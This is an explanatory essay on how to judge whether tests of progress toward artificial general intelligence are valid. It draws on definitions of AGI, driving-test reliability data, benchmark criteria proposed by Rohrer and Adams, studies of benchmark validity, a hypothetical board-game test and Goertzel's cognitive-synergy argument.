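# Validating Tests of Progress toward Artificial General Intelligence When the Evidence Is Qualitative

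## What a test of AGI progress is supposed to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. People can learn a language, plan a journey, follow an argument and pick up a new card game, and an AGI could do about the same range of things. A narrow system does well on particular tasks but lacks that breadth. Breadth is separate from skill. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman, while the first large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate.

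Researchers have proposed many tests to show how close machines have come to AGI. Some look like school exams, some are games, and one involves making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Passing one of these tests would show that a machine can do the task, but it is harder to say whether the machine would also be closer to AGI, partly because the term itself is unclear.

### The definition behind the test

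*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could be used almost anywhere a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and it became the title of a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. People have since used it for several different things, each of which calls for a different test.

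Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring progress against human cognition. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare a system on each one with a sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. On this view, a serious gap in even one faculty disqualifies a system, because it does not match the generality of human intelligence. No single task, however hard, could therefore serve as the test.

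OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A test of this definition would have to compare the machine's performance at jobs with that of the people who hold them now. A machine could meet OpenAI's definition and fail DeepMind's, because many human abilities earn nobody a wage and "most" allows the machine to fall short at some valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which like DeepMind's proposal starts from human abilities, explicitly limits its definition to human-level AI and treats economically valuable AI as a separate concept.

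The computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, according to the summary in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). He therefore rejects performance as the thing to measure. If a machine has practised a task a million times, doing it well is little evidence of intelligence. The tester has to find tasks the machine has never practised and see how much help it needs.

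Suppose a company built a system that did the work of accountants, translators and programmers better than they do, but needed a huge number of training examples for each new kind of task. The system would be well on its way to AGI by OpenAI's definition, but would have shown rather little progress by Chollet's. People could reach these two verdicts while agreeing on every fact about the system.

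Aguilera Briones checked the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim could pass under definitions based on task performance, but it failed under those that require a human-like profile of abilities or efficient learning. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence of machines replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well have changed since. The choice of definition can decide the result before anyone runs the test, unless the machine is strong enough to satisfy every definition.

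Even "human-level" leaves most of what a test needs unspecified. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ enormously from one another, and that there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them with a machine and no agreed way of adding up different abilities. Test designers have to settle all of this, and often do so without mentioning it. The ambiguity also makes forecasts hard to compare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to forecasters meaning different things by the term.

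### Final tests and partial-progress tests

Tests also differ in how far along a machine should be when it passes. A final test should show that someone has built human-level AGI, while a partial-progress test should show how far a system has come before that point.

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, gave the Turing test as an example of a final test, in which a machine has to convince judges over text chat that it is human. Another example was the robot college student, which has to get through university with examiners judging it just as they would a person. Researchers disagreed about which of these goals was the most meaningful, but Goertzel and Wigmore saw broad agreement that such goals made sense.

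They saw far less agreement on how to tell whether a system was 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way there. Candidate tests included finding the way around an unfamiliar kitchen and making coffee, answering questions about a story, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. Each of these seemed to some researchers to capture the crux of the problem, but others thought that a narrow program could probably game it, meaning pass it without the ability that the test should detect.

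Three years later, Goertzel (2014) came to the same view in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the whole field. He concluded that metrics for the achievement of human-level AGI "may be relatively straightforward", while metrics for partial progress "remain more controversial and problematic".

One reason is fairly easy to see. A final test can come close to being the thing itself. If AGI means doing what people can do, then a machine that enrols at a university, sits through the lectures, writes the essays and graduates is already doing a good deal of it, and the step from the result to the conclusion is short. A partial-progress test needs a longer step. Someone has to explain why this ability, at this level, lies on the road to the full range, and that takes a theory of how general intelligence fits together. Researchers have different theories. (Goertzel and Wigmore suspected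 that the difficulty lies in general intelligence itself, and that cleverer test designers would not remove it.)

The word "relatively" matters in Goertzel's conclusion, however, because a final test is only as straightforward as the definition of AGI it uses. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent, Musser reported that by some older definitions it had existed for years, while by others machines still lacked essential faculties.

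The task alone doesn't determine whether a test is final or partial. Goertzel and Wigmore include making coffee among the measures of incremental progress. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes it among possible working definitions of AGI, alongside the robot college student. Success at the same task would show some progress toward AGI in the first case and that AGI had been achieved in the second.

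### What a driving test can teach

People who design exams for humans call the property that a test should measure but cannot observe directly the construct. In a driving test, the construct is safe driving ability, but the examiner sees only one drive on one route and a number of faults. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe a test score as a proxy for the construct. In a test of AGI, the construct is general intelligence.

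Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or someone else does the judging. Baughan and Sexton (2001), in *Driving Tests*, checked this for the British practical test of the time. They had 366 candidates take it twice within a few days, without learning the first result until they had finished the second test. Only 64% got the same result both times, while 20% failed and then passed, and 16% passed and then failed. Two unrelated tests with the same pass rates (37% on the first occasion and 42% on the second) would have agreed about 52% of the time.

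The examiners probably didn't cause the inconsistency, since two examiners in the same car agree very well. Baughan and Sexton attribute most of it to candidates who take the test when they are only just good enough. In their simple model, one serious fault means failure, and a candidate commits serious faults at random, averaging one per drive. The chance of passing is then e⁻¹, or about 37%. The chance of getting the same result twice is 0.37² + 0.63², or about 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. A candidate who averages four serious faults gets the same result 96% of the time, nearly always a fail. So a test that is consistent for people far from the pass mark can be close to useless for people near it.

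One impressive run by a generative AI system may be luck. Burnell and colleagues warn that such a system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task, especially if the task has many steps.

Validity is how well evidence and reasoning support a particular interpretation of a result. A test can be reliable without giving much support to the interpretation people want. If a driving examiner marked down everybody who arrived in an old car, the results would be consistent, but they would be a worse measure of driving ability. Lee and Harris explain that a constant bias of this kind can reduce validity but does not reduce reliability.

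Validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself, as the driving data show. Baughan and Sexton also took nearly 30,000 people who had passed and matched their test records with what they reported about their first six months on the road. A low number of faults could be read as a forecast that a driver will have fewer accidents. The data didn't support that interpretation for men, and supported it only a little for women. The same score could also be read as a sign that a driver is safer than someone with many faults who drives just as far and as often at night. There was decent evidence for this second interpretation. People with many faults drove fewer miles and were less often on the road after dark, and once the researchers adjusted for age, mileage and night driving, more faults did go with more accidents.

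The same test result can also mean different things for people and machines. In the discussion under the 2011 article, Goertzel gave the example of verbal analogy problems. People who are good at them tend to be good at many other useful things, so a psychologist can infer that a person with a high score probably has other useful abilities. The programs of the time that solved such problems reasonably well had no other useful abilities, so their scores did not support the same inference.

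The conditions of a test also affect what its score shows. Burnell and colleagues imagine a test of memory for historical events, given to a system that can search the internet. A high score would show that the system can look up the events rather than remember them.

### Why so much of the evidence is qualitative

The driving researchers could check their interpretations against accidents. The maker of a medical test can do even better, by trying it on patients who certainly have the disease and on people who certainly do not. A test for AGI can be tried only on systems that certainly lack general intelligence. Everybody agrees that many machines are narrow, and if one of them passes a test that was supposed to require general intelligence, something is wrong with the test. But no machine is universally accepted as an AGI, so nobody can check that a real one would pass, or find out what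 score to expect from a system halfway there.

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of that time already qualified as AGI. Other researchers reject the example, and researchers can't calibrate a test against a disputed example. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, connects this to the vagueness of the goal, complaining in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) that there is no "reliable way to identify it".

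Human beings are the obvious substitute because everyone agrees that they have general intelligence, and the DeepMind proposal uses them this way. Testing people can establish what level of performance counts as human, but not whether a test that sorts people sensibly will also sort machines sensibly. The analogy problems are a reason to doubt that it will.

The field leans on qualitative evidence, which means demonstrations, cases, arguments and judgements in place of measurements. Examples include a film of a robot making coffee, an argument that no narrow program could follow a story, and an experienced researcher's impression after a week with a new model. The field has plenty of numbers as well, but a score of 85% on an exam measures performance on that exam, and the step from there to "closer to AGI" is usually an argument. In 2011, Goertzel wrote that without a rigorous analysis of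 the proposed tests, the whole discussion was "pretty qualitative and hand-wavy", and that he was not sure how he could convince anyone whose intuition differed from his own.

Some kinds of qualitative evidence are stronger than others. If someone claims that only a general system could pass a certain test, a single demonstration of a simple program passing it refutes the claim. A researcher's hunch that the test captures what is essential to intelligence is much weaker evidence, especially when other researchers have the opposite hunch.

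Anyone who has to judge one of these tests therefore needs answers to three questions. What criteria must a good test meet, if nobody can try it on a known AGI? Which of the proposed tests has anyone examined, and how did those tests fare? And how much can an informal argument establish, since part of the case will rest on one?

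## Stating the claim and choosing the criteria

Judging a test requires knowing what its users want to conclude from it. Suppose a language model solves most of a set of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted secondary-school students. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two claims that someone might base on this result. The first is that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and the second is that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The score is reasonable evidence for the first claim, because the problems call for similar techniques, and a doubter can check by giving the model the textbook questions. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

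The more a claim goes beyond what the tester measured, the more evidence it needs. A tester can measure accuracy on textbook questions directly, but mathematical reasoning is a construct, so the tester has to argue that the questions are a fair sample of it. As with the driving test, the same score can support one claim and not another. Salaudeen and colleagues discuss GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it has general reasoning abilities that carry over to areas outside any human specialism. The test is still worth using despite this limit.

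A claim about AGI goes far beyond what was measured, so the person making it should first define the construct. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that people in machine learning tend to go straight from a vague idea to a test. DeepMind's ten faculties are an attempt to provide the missing definition for general intelligence.

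### Four types of claim

*Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (Laird, Wray and colleagues, 2009) sorts the claims that researchers make about whole systems into four types. The paper came out of a 2008 workshop at the University of Michigan, which Goertzel attended.

The simplest type of claim is that a system can do something, such as plan a route or understand a paragraph. A second type is that a change to a system has improved it. For example, Soar, a program meant to supply the fixed machinery of a general mind, became more robust and better at learning between versions 7 and 8. Laird and colleagues thought that claims of improvement were probably the most common, because most researchers improve their systems bit by bit. A third type is that one system differs from a rival in what it can solve or how well it performs. The last type is that a system behaves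 like people in some respect.

These claims require different comparisons. One success may be enough to show that a system can do something, but a claim of improvement requires testing the old and new versions on the same tasks, and a claim of human likeness requires testing people on them too. The announcement that a new model is "closer to AGI" combines a claim of improvement with a comparison to humans. If the company has shown only that its new model beats its old one, it has supported only the claim of improvement. The new model could be far below human level, or earlier models could already have passed that level on these tasks.

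When researchers show that a system can do something, they normally claim sufficiency, meaning that the system's design is enough to produce the behaviour. One working program can establish this. A necessity claim, that no system without a certain feature could produce the behaviour, is much stronger. Laird and colleagues give the example of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 proposal that general intelligence requires a system that manipulates symbols. However many working programs have a feature, they can't establish that it is necessary, since the next program might do without it.

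The distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions also applies to the abilities that tests measure. Remembering what happened five minutes ago is plausibly necessary for AGI, but plainly not sufficient. A system that fails a test of this ability probably isn't an AGI, but a pass is very weak evidence that it is one. People who design tests can easily lose track of this. They argue convincingly that any AGI would pass, then treat a pass as a sign of AGI, which is a different claim that needs its own argument.

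### What to measure, and what the programmers put in

Once the claim is clear, the tester has to decide what to record. Laird and colleagues distinguish concrete metrics, which measure behaviour directly, from abstract ones. The concrete metrics include whether the system finds a solution, how good the solution is, how long it takes, and scalability, which is how performance changes as the problems get more complex. Because a program runs faster on a better computer, researchers often count the steps in a search instead of the seconds.

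Abstract metrics measure properties that nobody can determine from a single run. Generality is how wide a range of tasks and domains a system can handle. Robustness is how well it copes when the task changes or when some of its knowledge is missing or wrong. Taskability is the extent to which it can take on new tasks without help from a programmer who understands its internal workings. Most systems in 2009 could pursue only the tasks their programmers had given them, so taskability would have sharply distinguished them from people. Today's language models accept new tasks in plain English, and the difficult part is measuring how well they do them.

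Claims about AGI nearly always concern abstract properties, which testers must infer from concrete observations. This requires many trials on many tasks, and a way to measure how much the tasks differ. Otherwise, a developer could test a system on a hundred nearly identical tasks and report that it is very general. Laird and colleagues said that the field had no such measure.

Laird and colleagues warned against measuring only what comes out of a system and ignoring what went in. Two programs might both diagnose a rare disease correctly, one by working out the diagnosis from medical textbooks and the other by applying a rule that a doctor wrote by hand for that disease. Their behaviour is identical, but in the second program the doctor did most of the thinking. Laird and colleagues therefore distinguish between a system's fixed machinery, the knowledge that people programmed into it, and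 the knowledge that it learned. A test of general intelligence has to control for the programmed knowledge, or the result may mainly reflect how clever the engineers were.

Testing the effect of prior knowledge is fairly easy within a single system, because the tester can remove a piece of knowledge and see what changes. Comparing systems is harder, since they may represent what they know in completely different ways. A comparison of four systems on a few tasks in a single domain, sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, showed how hard it is to equalise what each system knows at the start. An alternative is to fix the level of performance and measure how much knowledge or training each system needs to reach it, and then how much more it needs for the next task.

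Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, put this idea into symbols. They write the performance of a system A on a task X as

P(X, A, K(X, A, K₀, t₀:tₙ)).

K₀ is the system's knowledge at the start, and the inner K is its knowledge after training on the task from time t₀ to time tₙ. Varying tₙ produces a learning curve. Suppose two systems both score 0.9 after a month, but one scored 0.85 on the first day and the other 0.05. A test given only at the end of the month would not show that the second system had learned far more. Bieger and colleagues object that most proposals since the Turing test have measured intelligence at a single point in time, which leaves out the adaptation that a general system is supposed to be good at.

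For a language model, K₀ includes much of what people have put on the internet, and a tester can't remove it. The usual control is to set tasks that people wrote after the model's training ended. The model can't have seen those exact tasks, but it may have seen thousands of similar ones.

### Criteria from AGI researchers

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* (2010), Brandon Rohrer proposed seven characteristics of a good benchmark.

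Rohrer says a benchmark has fitness if success on it solves the right problem. A company that measures safety by counting reported injuries could get a perfect score by having nobody do any work. This worries him because a benchmark sets a goal that a whole community of researchers may end up working towards. He also points out that rats sometimes do better than people at weighing risk and reward, so if a benchmark measured only how much reward a machine collected, scores might rise as machines went from human intelligence to that of a rodent.

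Rohrer's next criterion is breadth, which means that success takes a wide range of problem-solving ability. Researchers are tempted to narrow the task because narrow tasks give more eye-catching results and are easier to get funded. But human-level performance at chess or medical diagnosis had not carried over to other tasks, and he thought it better to keep the tasks broad from the start and raise the standard gradually.

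A benchmark has specificity if it gives a number rather than just a pass or fail. The Turing test gives a single verdict, which is of little use for a machine nowhere near passing. Rohrer suggests comparing machines with people of different ages, or even with other species. This would also help with range, the ability of a benchmark to give meaningful results for both primitive systems and those beyond human level.

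The other three criteria are more practical. The benchmark should be cheap to run and simple enough to describe accurately to someone with a secondary education. It should also have task focus, meaning that it scores a system on what it can do, regardless of how it was built. Rohrer wanted researchers to stop arguing about whose approach was closer to the human brain and compare results instead.

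Of the seven criteria on Rohrer's list, only fitness and breadth have much to do with whether a good score means what people say it means. A test of how fast a machine can multiply would do very well on the other five. It would be cheap and simple, and it could score both a pocket calculator and a supercomputer, regardless of how they were built. Rohrer called his list a straw man and invited others to improve it.

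*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, gives a more detailed list. It adapts eight characteristics that John Laird and Robert Wray had proposed for the environment, the tasks and the system itself. The environment should be complex, with varied objects that have an internal structure and affect one another. It should also change and be open, so that the system can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Regularities that matter to the task should appear on several time scales. Other agents should affect how well the system does, and the tasks should be complex, varied and new. The system's interactions with its environment should be complex but limited. The system should have limited computing resources and exist continuously over a long period.

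Adams and colleagues expected these conditions to exclude most narrow systems at the outset. The conditions can also show what a proposed test is missing. In one of the paper's own proposed tests, a machine works through the primary-school reading curriculum and takes the usual assessments. The stories describe a changing world, but the machine's own surroundings don't change much while it reads. Other agents affect its performance only if the class does group exercises.

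The tasks also have to cover enough abilities. Adams and colleagues list 14 areas of human competence, including perception, memory, planning, reasoning, social interaction, physical action, emotion and building things. Each task should address at least one area. For example, a machine might watch Ben move Sam's ball to another box while Sam is out of the room, then have to say where Sam will look for it. This requires a model of what someone else believes. The full set must cover all 14 areas, because a designer who has a convenient environment will otherwise tend to choose only the tasks that it makes easy to set.

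Adams and colleagues also suggest how to interpret partial success. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, in several different settings, its creators could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there. This directly addresses the problem of how to tell when a system is a quarter or half of the way to AGI (Goertzel is a co-author here too). The answer is not very secure, because counting areas gives social interaction the same weight as simple arithmetic and assumes that the last few areas are no harder to reach than the first few. Adams and colleagues concede that their roadmap provides no rigorous way to measure the percentage, and that their list of areas is an intuitive guide that is probably neither necessary nor sufficient.

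### Evidence from psychological testing

People who design psychological tests collect several kinds of evidence for an interpretation of a score. Content evidence shows that the tasks cover the important parts of the construct. Convergent evidence shows that the score agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that it agrees less with measures of different constructs. Predictive evidence shows that the score forecasts something that matters outside the test. The accident records in the driving study provided this kind of evidence. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) suggests testing whether scores predict performance in real-world use.

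Rohrer's breadth and the rule about the 14 areas both call for content evidence. Nothing in the AGI lists corresponds to the other three kinds of evidence. Evidence of those kinds would support the conclusion that a benchmark has fitness, but Rohrer doesn't say how to find out whether it does. Adams and colleagues count a task as a test of planning because a group of experts thinks it involves planning. They don't require anyone to check that systems good at one planning task are also good at the others. Neither list has a criterion for reliability.

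The omission is understandable, because researchers can check whether two tests agree only if a fair number of different systems can attempt both. In 2009, Laird and colleagues thought it was not yet feasible to compare general systems empirically beyond examples in single domains. Today, many language models can attempt almost any written test.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. No benchmark was trustworthy enough to serve as a standard for the rest, so they compared groups of benchmarks. If several benchmarks all measure reasoning, they should rank the models in a similar order, and that order should be less similar to the rankings from benchmarks that measure something else.

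The benchmarks of reasoning did agree with one another, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks of knowledge. A developer who reports high scores for both may therefore be reporting much the same thing twice. (It is also possible that reasoning and knowledge are distinct but tend to improve together as models get better in general, and Desai and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.)

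The scoring method also mattered. The researchers compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (turning down harmful requests) to see whether similar rankings went with a shared concept or a shared format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a solution exactly, and free answers marked by another language model. A shared format was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers divided the formats only by whether a language model did the marking, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. So when tests of different abilities use the same format and their results agree, the format may be part of the reason.

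Sometimes a benchmark seems to measure the wrong thing. In one item from BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that is bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning than to their rankings on other tests of bias. The items look right to a person reading them, and it took discriminant evidence to reveal the problem.

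A benchmark can pass this kind of check too. Developers had introduced tests of over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, because tests of refusal couldn't detect it. The two sets of tests ranked the models in nearly opposite orders, as expected if a cautious model does well on refusal tests and badly on over-refusal tests.

These methods are very useful here because they don't require a known AGI, but without one, agreement between tests can establish only so much. If every available test of general intelligence leaves out the same ability, the tests may agree closely and all be wrong. Predictive evidence is a better safeguard because it comes from outside the tests. For a test of partial progress, one could check whether the systems with the highest scores later learn unfamiliar jobs with less training or less engineering work.

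### What benchmark designers do in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how often benchmark designers provide evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly unsuitable ones. Then 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

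In 78% of the articles, the designers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their questions from datasets that happened to be available. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. In the rest, readers cannot tell a real difference from luck.

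Just over half of the articles (53%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. This count is generous because it includes cases where the designers only suggested that their approach captured what users want better than earlier ones did. Some articles compared the results with those of similar benchmarks (35%) or with human performance (32%).

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers read the same article in 46 cases, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. But Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every article, so an error of a few percentage points would not change the overall picture. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how a technically careful field could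 produce benchmarks with these weaknesses. AI researchers usually understand rigour as applying mathematical and statistical methods correctly and comparing many models on large benchmarks. A researcher can do all of this without checking that the benchmark measures the right thing.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon, state what the definition excludes and measure its parts separately. They should measure nothing else, so if a test requires answers in a strict format, they should check separately whether the model can produce that format. The tasks should represent the whole range of possible tasks. For instance, a school exam taken without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well on it may not do well with larger numbers. Designers who reuse old material should say so and discuss its weaknesses.

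Designers should also guard against contamination, which happens when a model has seen the questions or very similar ones during training, and keep some questions secret for later. The next recommendation is to use proper statistics when comparing models. Designers should then study the models' mistakes and change the benchmark if many are unrelated to the intended ability. Finally, they should justify each step from the definition through the tasks and scoring to the claim.

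Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its creators defined the task clearly, wrote new problems and reported results over several runs. However, models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school problems, but that its connection to logical reasoning needs more explanation.

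### When the criteria conflict

No test can fully satisfy every criterion, because some criteria conflict, as breadth does with practicality. *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence* (Rohrer, 2011) outlines two possible benchmarks that show this conflict. In the "direction task", a human coach guides a machine through a new task in an unfamiliar environment. The task could be almost anything, which makes the test extremely broad, but Rohrer admits that the test may be idealistic. His alternative is a collection of more specific tasks suited to the systems of the time, which gives up some of the breadth to be practical.

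The same pressure affects people who study benchmarks. Desai and colleagues left out any benchmark that needed human marking or more than one exchange with the model. These exclusions were sensible, since the study took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips even with them. But a good deal of general intelligence probably shows up in long tasks and in answers that only a person can judge.

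A numerical score can conflict with a test's fitness for its purpose. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark and give a precise percentage, but Bean and colleagues note that models can game them and that real uses rarely look like them. Free-text answers are closer to real use but harder to mark. Averaging results can also hide differences in generality. A system that succeeds at 90% of one half of the tasks and 10% of the other half averages 50%, the same as a system that succeeds at 50% of each half, although the second looks much more general.

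Task focus can also conflict with the need to control for programmed knowledge. Rohrer would judge systems only on what they can do, however their builders made them. He also reports that AGI researchers commonly feel that winning through large amounts of hand-built knowledge is a kind of cheating. A judge who looks only at performance can't tell whether a system won this way. The best compromise is probably to let builders use any method, but to choose tasks they could not have prepared for.

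Which criterion a tester can sacrifice depends on the claim being tested. Someone who wants to know whether this month's version of a program is better than last month's can accept a narrow test if it is cheap and gives a precise number. Someone testing the claim that a system is halfway to AGI can't sacrifice breadth or fitness, so the test will have to be expensive.

### An example: learning a new board game

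In a hypothetical test called "learn any new board game from its rulebook", designers create 40 unpublished games. For each game, the machine reads the rulebook and then plays ten matches against adults who have also just read it. The result is the share of matches the machine wins.

This result could support at least three claims. The narrowest is that the machine can learn new board games from their rulebooks about as well as an ordinary adult. A wider claim is that it can learn unfamiliar tasks from written instructions, and the widest is that it has made progress towards AGI. If the claim is the one about AGI, the test might do as follows on Rohrer's criteria.

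| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Doubtful | Learning from instructions is useful almost everywhere, but life seldom comes with a complete set of rules. |
| Breadth | Moderate | The games can differ a lot, but they are all board games. |
| Specificity | Good | The share of wins is a number, and the tester can report it for each kind of game. |
| Low cost | Poor | At an hour per match, the test takes 400 hours of human play, and the designers need to invent new games for the next round. |
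| Simplicity | Good | One sentence describes it. |
| Range | Moderate | Easier games suit weak systems, but a machine that beats everyone needs stronger opponents. |
| Task focus | Good | Any kind of program can take part. |

The environment meets some of the eight conditions in Adams and colleagues. Other players affect the result, the games are new, and a good player has to think about both the next move and the end of the match. But the environment is not open, because the rulebook lists every piece and every legal move. Computing resources are limited only if the tester sets a limit, such as a clock. The machine has no long-term existence if it starts afresh with each game. The tester could instead let it keep what it has learned and check whether the fortieth game takes less practice than the first.

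The test breaks the rule about covering every area of competence. It involves planning, reasoning, memory and learning, and a game with bluffing would add some understanding of other minds. Moving cardboard pieces would add a little physical action if the machine were a robot. Even then, the test would involve hardly any emotion or building. It could be one part of a larger set, but by the standard of Adams and colleagues, it can't by itself support a claim about AGI.

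Programmed knowledge is a serious problem because the machine may have read about thousands of existing games. If a "new" game is really draughts on an odd-shaped board, the machine may win mostly by reusing an old draughts strategy. One control is to have the machine play some games without the rulebook, learning only which moves are legal. If it wins just as often, it isn't getting much from the rules. Another control is to change one important rule halfway through a game and see whether the machine's strategy changes.

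The tester would still need evidence of validity. For content, the 40 games should represent the different kinds of board game, including cooperative and negotiation games, not just the ones that are easiest to program. Convergent evidence might come from asking the same machines to learn card games or to operate an unfamiliar device from its manual. The board game scores should agree more with those results than with chess strength or the ability to find a fact in a long document. For predictive evidence, the tester could observe the machines at work in offices and check whether those with the best scores also learn a new company's procedures fastest.

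Good results on content, together with sensible controls, would support the claim about board games reasonably well. The claim about written instructions would also need the convergent and predictive evidence. The claim about AGI would need all of this and results from many other tests, and it would still be doubtful if a program that was good at board games and useless at everything else could pass the test.

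## Checking whether a narrow system could pass

A program that could only play board games might do very well on the rulebook test. It would need little more than a way to turn written rules into code and a good method for searching through moves. People have underestimated narrow programs before. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, recalls that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence. The most successful chess programs instead searched a tree of moves and countermoves. One of them, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but Adams and colleagues point out that it could not use its skill on any other problem without a lot of reprogramming.

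One way to check a test is to ask what the simplest program that could pass it would look like. Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that, for tests of partial progress, the simplest such program would always be a narrow one, and that a half-built AGI would do worse. If they are right, these tests favour narrow programs over the partial AGIs they are meant to detect.

### The argument from cognitive synergy

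Goertzel and Wigmore saw no way to settle which tests a narrow program could game except to have many people try very hard, for a long time, to build such programs. They sketched a reason why general intelligence itself might rule out a better test, but didn't claim to know that it does.

Their explanation relies on a property they call trickiness. A feature of a whole system is tricky if it depends sensitively on the details of the system's construction. Timekeeping is tricky because a watch with one gear slightly too large doesn't keep time at all, whereas a wall with a few bricks missing still keeps out most of the wind. Goertzel and Wigmore hypothesise that general intelligence is also tricky, at least for machines with limited computing power. They observe that many complex systems behave this way, but they give no general argument that intelligence does and instead concentrate on one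 possible cause.

That cause is cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that general intelligence depends on many components helping one another, so that a partial set works poorly. Goertzel's AGI project, OpenCog, combined several kinds of memory, each with its own learning process. Goertzel and Wigmore imagine that human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with all ten would be an AGI, one with eight would be dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven could hardly do anything. They admit that reality is surely less neat, and that many different sets of components could probably produce AGI.

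A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose each task needs five of the ten components, chosen at random, and the system fails if any of the five is missing. A system with *k* of the components can then do a fraction C(*k*, 5) / C(10, 5) of the tasks, where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from *n*. If each task needed only one component, the system could do *k*/10 of them.

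| Components in place | Tasks done if each needs one component | Tasks done if each needs five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 60% | 2% |
| 7 | 70% | 8% |
| 8 | 80% | 22% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

When tasks need five components, the results look a lot like Goertzel and Wigmore's illustration and show why it is hard to say when a system is halfway to AGI. A machine with seven of the ten components is 70% built but can do only 8% of the tasks. Still, its score rises with every component. A tester with a thousand varied tasks could easily tell 2% from 8%, so synergy alone makes early progress look small but doesn't make it impossible to measure.

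The 2011 article offers no evidence for the hypothesis, but a reader named Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, described something similar in people with brain injuries. Psychologists can tell quite reliably that a patient has trouble planning, but planning needs several processes to work together, so it is hard to tell which one the injury damaged. Michael also mentioned that damage to one small area can cause a rare and specific symptom, such as confabulation (sincerely reporting false memories). This suggests that people can lose some components and keep much of the rest, which doesn't fit so well with a system that nearly stops working when three or four of its ten components are missing.

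Goertzel and Wigmore's conclusion requires a stronger premise, which they call tricky cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any task, there is a program that is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better than those six could. If so, a tester who ranks systems by score will put the narrow program far above the partial AGI on any test.

Goertzel and Wigmore give two possible reasons for believing this. Components that have to work with many others may be harder to build than components for a simple system, and may also need to be more complicated. They say this matched their experience with OpenCog, where fitting a process tightly to the others usually took more work than preparing a similar one for use on its own.

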